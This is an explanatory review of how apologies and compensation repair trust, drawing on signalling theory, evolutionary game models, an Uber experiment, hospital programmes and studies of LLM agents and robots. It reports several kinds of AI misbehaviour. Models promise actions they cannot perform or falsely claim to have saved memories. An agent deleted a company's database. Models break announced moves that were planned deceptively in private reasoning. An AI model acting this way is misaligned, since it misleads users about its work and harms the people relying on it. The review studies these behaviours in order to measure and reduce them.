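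An apology tells customers something about a firm only if good firms apologise more often than bad ones. This can happen because apologising costs good firms less, because they gain more from keeping the customer, or because good and bad firms fail in different situations. Halperin and colleagues expect the gain from keeping the customer to matter most in repeated dealings, since a bad firm's customers will eventually realise it is bad and leave anyway.

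The model also predicts that apologies work best when the customer is unsure. Suppose good firms are three times as likely as bad ones to apologise. A customer who thinks the firm has a 50% chance of being good will raise that to 75% after an apology, while one who starts at 95% will rise only to 98%.

An apology can put a firm at risk even if it pays no money. If the firm promises to do better, customers may judge its next failure more harshly, and if it admits to being bad at one kind of job, it may lose that work. Boing Boing's *Economics of apologies* (2014), which reposts a column by Ho, describes a study by Lee and colleagues of companies' annual reports. Companies that accepted responsibility for bad earnings had higher share prices a year later than those that didn't, but this is a correlation, and better-run companies may be more willing to admit mistakes.

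Laboratory evidence gives the theory some support. Ho tested it with a variant of the trust game, in which one player decides whether to entrust money to another, and found that communication mattered in a way that fitted the model. In experiments published in 2009, Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found that people saw costly apologies as more sincere than free ones. Ohtsubo and other colleagues later tested the same relationship in seven countries, and Halperin and colleagues cite that work as evidence that costly apologies can work better than cheap ones.

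Compensation can make an apology seem more sincere than it is. Paying $100 is a much smaller sacrifice for a large company than for a street trader, so a victim who looks only at the amount could easily overrate the sincerity of the company's apology.

*Predictable and predictive emotions* points out that anonymous strangers who are known to have broken someone's trust often win it back with promises and apologies that involve no sacrifice. A sacrifice is therefore not necessary to regain trust, and matters more for whether that trust is justified.

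### How high the price must be

Several researchers have simulated populations in which players copy the strategies of higher scorers. These simulations show how well costly apologies survive once other players learn to abuse them. In the two models by Han, Martinez-Vaquero and their colleagues, the apology is a payment from the offender to the victim. As before, *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit to the other player.

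In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, Han, Pereira and colleagues studied a strategy in which one player proposes an agreement before the first round. If the other player accepts, anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the victim as an apology. Refusing to pay ends the relationship and brings a larger penalty. The proposer pays to set up the agreement.

The most instructive rival is a faker that accepts the agreement, defects in every round and apologises each time. Leave out errors and the cost of the agreement, and call the price of an apology *γ*. Each round then pays as follows:

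- An honest player earns *b* − *c* against another honest player and *γ* − *c* against a faker.
- A faker earns *b* − *γ* against an honest player and 0 against another faker.

In a large population divided equally between the two, honest players do better if

(*b* − *c*) + (*γ* − *c*) > (*b* − *γ*) + 0,

which simplifies to *γ* > *c*. The apology must cost more than the cooperation it replaces.

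Han and colleagues derive the full conditions, accounting for errors and costs. In their main example, *b* is 2, *c* is 1, there is a 90% chance of another round, and one move in twenty goes wrong. Setting up the agreement costs 1, an apology costs 2, and the penalty for refusing to apologise is 2.5. The table gives the limits their formulas imply for these settings.

| Rival strategy | What keeps it in check | Limit |
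|---|---|---|
| Refuses all agreements and always defects | A cheap enough agreement | Below 18 |
| Accepts, always defects and always apologises | An expensive enough apology | Above 1.08 |
| Accepts, always defects and never apologises | A large enough penalty | Above 2.15 |

The example meets all three conditions, and honest apologisers made up the whole population about 75% of the time. Without the agreement and its penalty, a similar apologising strategy took over the population 23% of the time, while players who accepted apologies but never made any did so 48% of the time. Apologisers could hold off those players without a penalty only if cooperation were worth more than six times its cost. Han and colleagues also found that the best price for an apology was much higher with an agreement than without one.

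In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (2015), Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues let players choose what to do after an agreement broke down. When nobody could apologise, the most successful players proposed and kept agreements, but defected for the rest of the game once someone broke one. Apology and forgiveness replaced this revenge if apologising cost at least as much as cooperating. They did best when apologising also cost less than the penalty for breaking the agreement.

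When an apology cost less than cooperating, players who faked apologies took over. If one move in ten went wrong, these apologies led to less cooperation than having no apologies. When an apology cost far more than cooperating, around seven times as much in one version of the model, players went back to revenge.

The lower limit here is below the 3.5 points in the earlier example. Under the usual payoffs, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 extra points, so cooperation is the better plan if an apology requires giving up more than 2. But a player who is determined to defect, and whose only alternative is to be shunned, will give up as many as 3.5 points to apologize. Requiring 3 points would therefore lead a calculating offender to cooperate, but it would not expose a determined one, who would still apologize.

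### When fakers sometimes get caught

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, apologising lowers a player's payoff, and fake apologies can be detected. Some players use grim trigger but apologise after defecting by mistake and forgive others who apologise. Rosenstock and O'Connor call this strategy "guilt-prone" because guilt makes people behave this way. Fakers always defect and then apologise, but each fake apology succeeds only with a certain probability. Once one fails, the guilt-prone player stops cooperating with that faker for good.

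The payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Games last 20 rounds on average, and one move in a hundred goes wrong. By Rosenstock and O'Connor's formulas, if every fake apology succeeds, each apology must take at least 1 point from the apologizer to stop fakers from invading a guilt-prone population, the same amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating. If one fake in twenty fails, the minimum falls to about 0.03 points.

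Guilt-prone players can keep fakers out of an established population more easily than they can spread through a mixed one. In 10,000 simulations from random starting mixes, they won most often at an apology price of 0.4 when 95% of fake apologies succeeded, and at 0.2 when 90% did. When fakes were easier to spot, any price hurt guilt-prone players. Constant defection remained stable throughout, so a good apology rule did not guarantee that cooperation would start.

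This suggests that a little auditing can replace a lot of compensation if users deal with the same agent many times and stop relying on it as soon as they catch a false apology, but neither condition holds for a customer who uses an agent twice a year.

### Making amends only when others do

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarises a model in which players keep count of their offences and accept a lower payoff to relieve their guilt. When they did this whatever their partners' attitude, players without guilt took advantage of them, so cooperation did not emerge. Cooperation thrived when they did it only with partners who did the same.

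*Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) adds a cost for finding out whether the partner feels guilty. In a population where everyone meets everyone, guilt that depends on the partner's guilt can spread if it costs about as much as cooperating and the checking cost is low. For games of ten rounds with *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and a guilt cost of 1, it meets the paper's condition for beating constant defectors with a checking cost of up to about 0.73. Unconditional guilt disappears in such a population, but it can survive in networks where players meet only their neighbours, because guilt-prone players form clusters that protect them from exploiters.

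Two features of the model limit how well it applies to accidents. No player defects by mistake, so guilt reforms only deliberate offenders. The guilty player also punishes itself without compensating the victim.

O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, stresses that evolutionary models explain which behaviour succeeds, regardless of what causes it. An agent could therefore make amends without guilt, just as it can be contrite without remorse. But an agent that serves the public should not copy the conditional rule, because a company owes a customer compensation for a lost file even if that customer has never apologised to anyone.

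### The Uber experiment

In 2017, Halperin and colleagues tested Ho's theory on 1.5 million Uber riders in six of the company's largest markets. They chose riders whose trips were among the 5% most delayed in their city, usually arriving 10 to 15 minutes or more after the estimated time. An earlier analysis had found that such riders later spent 5% to 10% less with Uber than similar riders whose trips were on time.

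An hour after the late trip, riders received an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both or neither. One version of the apology was basic, another admitted that the estimate had been Uber's fault, and a third promised to work on better arrival times. The researchers followed the riders for 84 days. The table shows averages for the first week, with the value of coupons subtracted from spending.

| What riders received | Spending | Trips | Took another trip |
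|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $45.42 | 2.848 | 67.4% |
| Apology only | $45.75 | 2.851 | 67.2% |
| Coupon only | $45.74 | 2.877 | 68.0% |
| Apology and coupon | $45.65 | 2.879 | 67.9% |

The coupon clearly led to more trips, while apologies alone made almost no difference. The effect on spending is less clear because the averages are similar for all three treatments. After adjusting for city, date and riders' histories, Halperin and colleagues estimate that a coupon, with or without the basic apology, raised spending in the first week by about 1.5%. Apologies without a coupon had no significant effect on spending.

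Over 84 days, riders who received only an apology spent an estimated 0.6% to 1.4% less than those who received nothing, depending on the wording. Each estimate is weak, but the downward trend for apologies without coupons was statistically clear. The benefit of a coupon lasted better, unless the coupon came with a promise to improve.

All these effects are small. If a late trip lowers spending by 5% to 10% and a coupon raises it by 1.5%, the coupon recovers less than a third of the loss. However, only about 30% of riders opened the emails, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

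Repeated apologies did worse. In a smaller part of the experiment, the first apology with a coupon raised spending by about 2%, but a second one, after another late trip, made no significant difference. After three late trips, riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less and took fewer trips than riders who had received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues explain this by treating an apology as a promise that each new failure breaks.

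Apologies also worked least well after moderately late trips. The model predicts this because a moderate delay is the strongest evidence of a bad firm. Even a good firm is sometimes slightly late, and extreme delays usually have an outside cause.

It is still uncertain how far the coupon worked as a signal, because riders may simply have liked the discount. Halperin and colleagues compared it with a $5 promotion that Uber sent at random times, and found that the random promotion's effect on first-week spending was 8.3% lower. But riders could use that promotion several times within a week, and the discounts directly reduced net spending. An experiment at the ride company Via also found that a coupon helped after a bad ride but not at a random time. The Via coupon helped after late pickups but not after late arrivals.

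A coupon is an odd signal because it costs the company nothing if the rider never comes back. A cash refund would test the theory better. Three of the four authors worked at Uber when they did the research, though the company had no right to review the manuscript.

Compensation sometimes works less well than a free apology, as in an experiment on an auction website that Halperin and colleagues describe. The seller in that experiment offered money in return for a better rating, which customers may have seen as a bribe. An operator that pays a customer only if she withdraws a complaint risks the same reaction.

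### Apologies and offers in hospitals

Hospitals have tried both apologies and compensation. By 2014, 36 American states had laws encouraging doctors to apologise, according to Boing Boing. The rationale is that doctors keep quiet because they fear lawsuits, and that patients often sue because they are angry that nobody apologised. Many of these laws stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. But Ho's theory suggests that making an apology safer for the doctor also makes it a weaker signal.

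The evidence on these laws is mixed. Ho and Elaine Liu found that doctors' apologies affect patients' inclination to sue, and argued that apologies help. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, a 2019 study by Benjamin McMichael and colleagues, found that the laws made lawsuits more likely for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery.

In a disclosure-and-offer programme, a hospital investigates an injury, tells the patient what went wrong and offers compensation if its care was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that after the University of Michigan's health system adopted such a programme, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The health system also resolved claims faster and spent less on compensation and legal costs.

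The study compared the years before and after the programme began, so it can't show that the programme caused the fall. Malpractice claims were also declining across Michigan during part of that time. The health system employed its own doctors and owned its insurer, which made it easier to accept responsibility on a doctor's behalf than it would be elsewhere. Fewer lawsuits also don't prove that patients trusted the hospital again. Still, the figures give operators of AI agents some reason to doubt that admitting fault and offering to pay must lead to ruinous claims.

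### What can count as a cost for an AI agent

*Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* notes that apology sustains cooperation provided that the offending agent bears the cost itself. In the simulations, a program that gives up points after a mistake ends up with a lower score, so others copy it less. An agent in ordinary use has no money of its own, so a refund from the company's account takes nothing away from it. A language model can also offer compensation that nobody has authorised, and making that offer takes nothing away from the model either.

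The company that runs the agent can bear a cost, and so can its insurer or the user. The table gives the main possibilities.

| Cost | Who bears it | What it tells the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the harm | Operator | The operator values future business |
| Guaranteed payment for each future failure | Operator | The operator expects few failures |
| Bond that the operator forfeits after another failure | Operator | The same, and the money is available |
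| Insurance | Insurer, and the operator through its premiums | Little, unless premiums depend on the agent's record |
| Lost permissions | Mostly the user, who gets less help | Little, but the agent can do less damage |
| Work to undo the damage | Whoever pays for the computing and staff time | Little about the agent, more about the operator if its staff do the work |

The best of these apologies show what the operator believes about the agent, and the operator may be mistaken. None of them shows that the agent is sorry.

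A refund for a past failure costs the same whether or not the operator has fixed the fault, so it signals only that the operator wants to keep the customer. A guarantee about future failures costs more if the fault remains. Suppose an operator earns $2 a job and promises $40 for every failure. The guarantee costs $0.40 a job if the repaired agent fails once in a hundred jobs, which leaves the operator a profit, but $4 a job if the agent still fails once in ten, which means a loss. As long as customers can detect and prove failures, only an operator that believes in the repair has a good reason to offer the guarantee.

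Low payments allow the same abuse that apologies that cost little did in the simulations. If fixing a fault would cost $100,000 a year and refunds cost $20,000 a year, a company that cares only about profit will keep paying refunds. Each customer may receive a prompt apology and a full refund while the agent keeps making the same mistake. The company would have a reason to fix the fault only if the payments exceeded the cost of the repair or customers left.

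Bonds suit dealings between two AI agents. Each agent's operator could deposit $1,000 with the marketplace where the agents trade. The marketplace would use the deposits to pay the buyer if a delivery failed, or the seller if the buyer made a false claim. This resembles the agreement in Han and colleagues' model, where the terms and penalties are settled in advance. Neither agent has to judge the other's sincerity, but the marketplace needs a reliable record of what happened.

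Insurance matters most for losses the operator can't afford. A small company whose agent deletes a customer's only database might go bankrupt before it can compensate the customer. But an operator with full cover and a fixed premium pays nothing extra when its agent fails again. If the operator has to pay the first part of each loss, and its premium rises after each claim, it still has a financial reason to prevent the next one.

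Taking away permissions protects the victim whether or not it signals anything. If PocketOS's agent had lost access to tokens that could delete storage volumes, it could not have repeated the accident, however it felt about the restriction. An agent gives up nothing by offering to accept such a restriction. An operator that limits its own product may lose sales, so its decision is slightly more informative than the agent's offer.

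An agent's work to undo the damage can be very useful and still be a poor signal of sincerity. People take a colleague's weekend of unpaid repairs seriously because the colleague gave up free time, but an agent can work through the night for a few dollars of computing time. An operator that charges by use could even bill the victim for the repair. The operator should cover that cost itself and have staff check the result.

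Credit toward future jobs is worth little to someone who no longer wants to use the agent, and nothing to a stranger whose medical records it leaked, so both should receive money instead. If the same fault has already led to two apologies and two credits, the Uber results suggest that a third round may drive the customer away. The operator would do better to take the agent off that task until someone has fixed the fault.

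## Checking whether an agent's conduct matches its apology

Compensation can show that an operator expects its agent to do better, but the victim still has to find out whether the agent does. Follow-through, meaning conduct that matches what the apology implied, is easy to observe in a game because the next move is recorded.

### What four models did after apologising

The most direct evidence comes from Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a prisoner's dilemma scored in penalties, so lower numbers were better. In the conventional version, mutual cooperation cost each agent 2 points and mutual defection cost each 6. An agent that cooperated while the other defected took 10, and the defector took none. Two other versions had different penalties for mutual cooperation or mutual defection.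 Each game went as follows:

1. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had ended. They chose the outcome themselves, so neither copy had really made the move attributed to it.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse, trust repair and politeness.
3. Each copy saw the other's decision, message and reason.
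4. Both chose whether to cooperate or defect, and the game ended.

In 480 games, the copies knew only the last outcome. In another 7,680, they also read a description of the round before, including who had apologised. A second experiment with compensation added 480 more, for 8,640 game records in total.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised every time its partner had exploited it. Claude's apologies depended heavily on what had happened in earlier rounds. After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% if only Claude had. It sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation too, but only in the version where mutual cooperation carried a 5-point penalty.

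The table shows how often each side cooperated on the next move after the first agent had defected and apologised.

| Model | Exploited its partner: apologiser cooperated | Exploited its partner: partner cooperated | Both had defected: apologiser cooperated | Both had defected: partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
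| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising. But they apologised after nearly all their defections, so a partner who knew the model could have predicted its cooperation without reading the message. Claude's apologies were more informative. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it hadn't. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often if it had apologised (49%) than if it hadn't (94%).

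GPT-5.5's partner defected in about a third of the games after being exploited, even though GPT-5.5 had apologised. This does not necessarily mean the repair failed, because two players using contrite tit for tat also go through one round of retaliation before both cooperate again. The experiment ended too soon to show whether these agents would also have returned to cooperation.

After being exploited, Mistral apologised every time, then cooperated in only about 20% of games. Retaliating against a defector is ordinary tit for tat, but Mistral's behaviour is harder to excuse because it had just apologised for a harm it had suffered. The reasons the models gave were no better a guide to whether cooperation would follow. When Claude had exploited its partner and chose "trust repair" as its reason, both sides cooperated on the next move about 74% of the time in the games with history, compared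 with about 23% when Mistral gave the same reason in the same position.

Some of the mismatches between apology and conduct look like confusion. Option A was defection and Option B was cooperation. In one game, Claude apologised, proposed that both sides play Option A "so we both do better", and then played it. An agent that has the labels backwards can keep its word and still do harm. Ufeoshi and colleagues caution that the messages don't establish deliberate deception.

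### When the models could pay

In the second experiment, an agent that apologised could take over some of its partner's penalty points. No model took over any points after cooperating. The next table covers the 30 games per model in which the agent had exploited its partner. The last two columns include only the games in which it took over points.

| Model | Games in which it paid | Average payment | Apologiser cooperated | Partner cooperated |
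|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% |

Gemini's results suggest that payment might win over a victim. Gemini cooperated in all 30 games, while its partner cooperated in all 8 games with a payment but only 4 of the 22 without one. With Claude, however, mutual cooperation was less common after payment. Both sides cooperated in 3 of the 14 games in which Claude paid and in 9 of the 16 in which it apologised without paying.

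This is a weak test of the theory that a costly apology separates sincere offenders from insincere ones. The payment changed the scores the agents saw before their next move, but it did not affect any later payoff.

The design also makes it hard to explain why Mistral's payments failed, because every agent played a copy of itself. In this experiment, exploited Mistral agents defected in 59 of 60 games, compared with 2 of 60 for GPT-5.5. Mistral's apologies may have been unconvincing, or exploited Mistral agents may tend to defect whatever apology they receive. Pairing an apologetic Mistral agent with an exploited GPT-5.5 agent would help separate the two explanations.

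The models also chose when to apologise and pay, so the games in which Claude apologised may have differed in other ways from those in which it didn't. The figures therefore show associations and can't establish that apologising changed anyone's behaviour. The offender's prompt also used the word "chose" for its defection and didn't suggest an accident, so these models may have been apologising for what looked like a deliberate act.

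### Promises an agent cannot keep

An apology can fail before the agent acts again if the agent has no means of doing what it promises. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow but won't run again until the user writes. "I'll remember that next time" is just as empty if the agent has no memory between conversations.

Researchers sent 293 requests for some later action to four fairly small models that anyone can download. The models had no tools, and their instructions didn't explain what they could do after replying. In 45.9% of responses, the models promised something impossible or claimed to have done something they hadn't. The rate was 82% for requests to remember something. The automated checker was somewhat too strict, but the overall rate would still be at least 31.5% if every disputed case were decided in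 the models' favour. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of responses, though it also judged the responses.

Even when the models had a tool for saving notes to memory, 10.4% of their responses included a false claim to have saved a preference.

Tang and colleagues tested requests, not apologies, but an operator could run the same check on an apology before sending it. Suppose the bakery's agent writes, "From now on I'll compare invoice numbers." The operator can check whether the agent has somewhere to store that rule and has stored it. In their tests without tools, having the model rewrite the replies that the checker flagged cut failures by 42.5 percentage points. The rewriting made the replies honest but didn't get anything done, so if the bakery's owner needs the invoice check, somebody still has to add it.

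### How easily cooperation shifts

Even when an agent can keep a promise, whether it does may depend on the wording of its instructions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told pairs of agents to be strategic and maximise their own payoffs, then had them play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the instructions were a plain paragraph and in 23.0% when they were a descriptive bullet list with the same meaning.

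The largest effect of format was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 8 for DeepSeek V3.2. Other changes mattered less. Describing the game differently moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19 points. Presenting the history differently moved it by up to 6 points and had no clear effect on the other three models. The effect of the description on GPT-5.2 was much larger between two agents (75 points) than against fixed opponents (27 on average), presumably because each agent reacts to the other's changed behaviour.

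Ufeoshi and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so the difference between Claude's 73% and 41% could shrink, disappear or grow under another wording. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that claims based on such simulations should be no stronger than the checks behind them. By that standard, the apology results are good evidence that follow-through differs between models under one set of prompts, but poor evidence of how Claude or Mistral will behave in a product.

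An agent's conduct can also vary with the language it uses. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, ran the same games in English and Vietnamese and found that language sometimes affected behaviour as much as the choice of model. In *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), Claude 3.5 agents cooperated with each other in English but incurred the highest penalties in every other language tested. Those models are now old, but an agent that apologises in several languages still needs testing in each.

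The kind of game can matter just as much. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write a private plan, announce a move and then act, in six different games. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. Models also differed in whether they treated an announcement as binding, so an apology that works between two copies of one model may mean something different to another company's agent.

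### Experiments with errors in play

A few recent experiments introduce errors during the game, though none of them combines the errors with spoken apologies.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies, then ran these as programs in matches of 1,000 rounds. Most of the cooperative strategies roughly followed tit for tat. With the simplest prompt, pairs of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies averaged 3.00 points a round without errors and 2.62 when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. Claude's fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Two players who always tried to cooperate would have averaged 2.89 with the same error rate, so most of the loss came from how the strategies reacted to errors.

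In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made one player act aggressively in round 6, and the language-model agent retaliated. When the player made a generous move in round 7, the agent returned to cooperation. A caption calls the generous move an apology, though it involved no words. One demonstration can't show how often this would work.

Recovery may be harder after a longer conflict. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a fairly small reasoning model played 30-round games against fixed strategies and could see only the last ten rounds. As mutual defections filled that record, the model increasingly mistook a tit-for-tat opponent for one that always defects, so it kept defecting. It rarely recovered once it had settled on a wrong belief, although a single cooperative move would have shown it which opponent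 it faced. The model's own choices led to the conflict in these games, but an accident could fill the record with defections too.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) offers a good way to measure trust without asking agents about it. Agents in a team had to combine answers to four puzzles. Checking a teammate's puzzle cost a coin, while relying on a wrong answer could eliminate the agent that submitted it. Chen scripted one teammate to fail in chosen games. Chen then compared each model with a copy that had no memory of earlier games, which showed how much the model would check a stranger.

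Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 4.9 checks a game without memory and 1.3 when the scripted teammate had always been right. When the teammate instead failed in the first game, Opus averaged 2.1 checks a game over the ten reliable games that followed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable teammate after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were further apart, about the same as after a single failure.

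### Linking the apology to a change in behaviour

In most of these experiments, a model can apologise without changing anything else. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) designed an agent that changes its priorities when it apologises. They call the method Act-Assess-Apologise.

1. Before anyone uses the agent, it learns several ways of doing its job, each of which puts different objectives first.
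2. In use, it takes an action and observes whether the user is upset.
3. If so, it looks for something that has just gone wrong, such as a table it has pushed out of place, and blames itself for that.
4. It apologises, using a template that names the harm and promises to avoid it.
5. It raises the minimum score that it will accept on that objective and switches to a way of working that meets the new minimum, if it has learned one.

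The method changes these minimums, or thresholds, rather than the weights on the objectives. Suppose running over a cat's tail scores −50 on the objective of protecting the cat, and leaving the cat alone scores 0. With a threshold of −50, any behaviour is acceptable. After an apology, the threshold rises to 0, and the agent tries to reach it before improving its score on anything else. If the method changed the weights instead, a large enough reward for finishing the job quickly could still outweigh the harm to the cat.

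Harland and colleagues tested the method in two simulated living rooms. The agent had to collect rubbish without moving the table or running over the cat's tail, but neither room allowed it to do all three. Simulated users cared about the table, the cat, both or neither. In the second room, when the user cared only about the cat, the agent went from always running over the tail to never doing so in six of the eight starting configurations. It usually needed only one apology.

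When the user cared about both, the agent in that room protected the table, ran over the tail and apologised in all 800 episodes. Its apology template did at least include a statement that it could not improve further. In the first room, the agent often avoided upsetting such a user by never collecting the rubbish. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable when the possible harm is serious.

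The test assumes that the agent can always tell whether the user is upset, and that users are upset only by things on a predefined list. Real users may be angry about something else, or may not yet know that their files are gone. The method would also miss harm to a third party who isn't present. The agent harmed the cat because it had learned to put other objectives first, so the experiment shows an agent adapting to a user's preferences more than correcting an accident. A language-model agent would need some equivalent of the threshold, such as a software rule that stops it from paying the same invoice number twice.

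### A test an evaluator could run

An evaluator could combine the strengths of these designs. For example, the agent under test could sell parts to a buyer's agent over about 40 orders, with neither agent knowing which order will be the last.

1. Plant accidents at chosen points. In some games, the test software changes a correct shipment after the agent has sent it. The agent could not have prevented this, so these games show only how the pair recovers. In others, the software contains a trap that the agent could learn to avoid, such as an address book that lists an old warehouse first. These games can show whether the agent repeats its mistake. Include single accidents, two close together and two far apart, as well as matching games without any.

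2. Assign the response at random. After an accident, the buyer receives no message, a plain report of the facts, an apology with a promise, or the same apology with compensation. The plain report separates the effect of apologising from the effect of being informed. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which the experimenters and not the models determined what each agent announced. A further group of agents should choose their own response, because assigned apologies can't show when an agent would apologise unprompted.

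3. Continue for at least 20 orders after the last accident. This leaves time for a round of retaliation to end and for the trap to catch the agent again.

4. Vary the buyer. Use copies of the agent, models from other companies and programs with fixed rules. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) lists 13 such rules. A buyer that always cooperates shows whether the agent takes advantage of forgiveness, while grim trigger shows how it behaves when no apology can help.

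5. Repeat everything with reworded instructions, different memory formats, other languages and swapped labels for the options. Before each game, ask the agent what each option does.

Accidents are easier to study when they happen at known points than when they happen randomly at a low rate. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) estimates that language models already depart from the nearest simple strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds, so a few extra random errors would be hard to distinguish from these departures.

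A test of whether people would trust the agent again should use human buyers. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with human players in a large networked game. The closest model roughly reproduced how average cooperation changed over time, but its individual players varied less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours.

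Existing benchmarks suggest some measures. *M3-BENCH* (2026) records retaliation, forgiveness and whether actions match promises. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) includes a simulation in which two agents try to rebuild trust to 90% of its maximum within 150 steps.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Misplaced apologies | Share of games without any harm by the agent in which it still apologises |
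| Empty promises | Share of promises that the agent had no means of keeping |
| Recurrence | How often the agent falls into the same trap again, per opportunity |
| Recovery | Orders until cooperation returns to 90% of its level in the matching games without accidents |
| Remaining suspicion | Paid checks by the buyer, compared with a buyer that has no memory of the accident |

The evaluator should compare how often mistakes recur and how cooperation recovers under each randomly assigned response, and should count the games in which cooperation never returns rather than leave them out of the average. Detecting a change in how often a rare mistake happens takes many games. If an agent repeats a mistake 10% of the time without an apology and 5% of the time with one, the evaluator needs about 430 separate games in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance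 level.

Recurrence and recovery should be scored separately. If the apology brings the buyer back within two orders but the agent keeps shipping to the old warehouse, the recovery score will look excellent even though the buyer is still losing parts.

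## Restoring reliance to the level the record supports

Repair should aim for a warranted level of reliance, which may be higher or lower than before the accident. Sometimes the earlier level was a mistake, and an apology doesn't justify returning to it. For example, it would not have been sensible to give PocketOS's agent another token that could delete the company's database, no matter how well it apologized.

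### The cost of trusting too much or too little

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, ran an experiment whose scoring shows both kinds of loss. In a simulated hospital, people decided before each delivery whether to let a robot take medicine to patients' rooms on its own or to steer it by remote control. Steering earned 30 points. Sending the robot alone earned 50 if it succeeded and lost 100 if it failed. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, so sending it alone earned an average of

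0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points.

Any message that made people more willing to send this robot alone therefore lowered their expected score, by 17.5 points for each delivery they would otherwise have steered. The robot would have to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to score as well as steering. If engineers raised its success rate to 95%, it would average 42.5 points per delivery on its own, and anyone who still steered it would score 12.5 points less per delivery.

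People's trust doesn't always follow such changes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which people reported more trust in a robot over several sessions even though its error rate stayed the same. That can be reasonable if they have learned where the robot goes wrong. In another study they cite, logistics staff came to trust an imperfect AI planner as they learned to anticipate its suggestions and adjust them.

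*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) suggests that a robot could also counter excessive trust by adding warnings or asking for confirmation at critical steps. An operator that only tries to raise trust after an accident neglects the risk that people will trust the robot too much.

### When the robot fails again

In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. Depending on the group, the robot responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None fully restored people's view of its trustworthiness, and denials did worst throughout. Apologies, explanations and promises did restore the belief that the robot meant well, but not the belief in its ability or integrity.

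Robert saw this as support for the "three strikes" adage, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). But *When Robots Say No* (2025) points out that people may not have had time to regain trust before the next mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that a third mistake destroys trust for good. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023), a related experiment by the same pair, the robot picked the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth of ten attempts, so people saw two correct picks between mistakes and only one after the last.

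That robot was right 70% of the time throughout, so anyone who fully believed its promise that "I'll do better next time and get the right box" would have been wrong. People who gave it low ratings for ability may have been showing good judgement more than holding a grudge.

People may not change their opinion of a robot after it improves. Esterwood warned that the robot may then never get the chance to show its improvement. Robert added that workers who bypass the robot may perform worse and could even lose their jobs.

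Wording seems to matter little overall. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes the pair's later analysis of 22 experiments with 3,763 people. Attempting to repair trust worked better than making no attempt, but Esterwood called the effect too small to be practically meaningful.

Promises carry an extra risk because they can be broken. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), a robot's words repeatedly failed to match its other signals. People trusted it significantly less when it made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. But Tabatabaei and colleagues cite another experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. A promise may be the most tempting response to a first failure, but also the most damaging if the agent fails again. An operator can safely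 promise only what it controls, such as having staff check every payment for a month.

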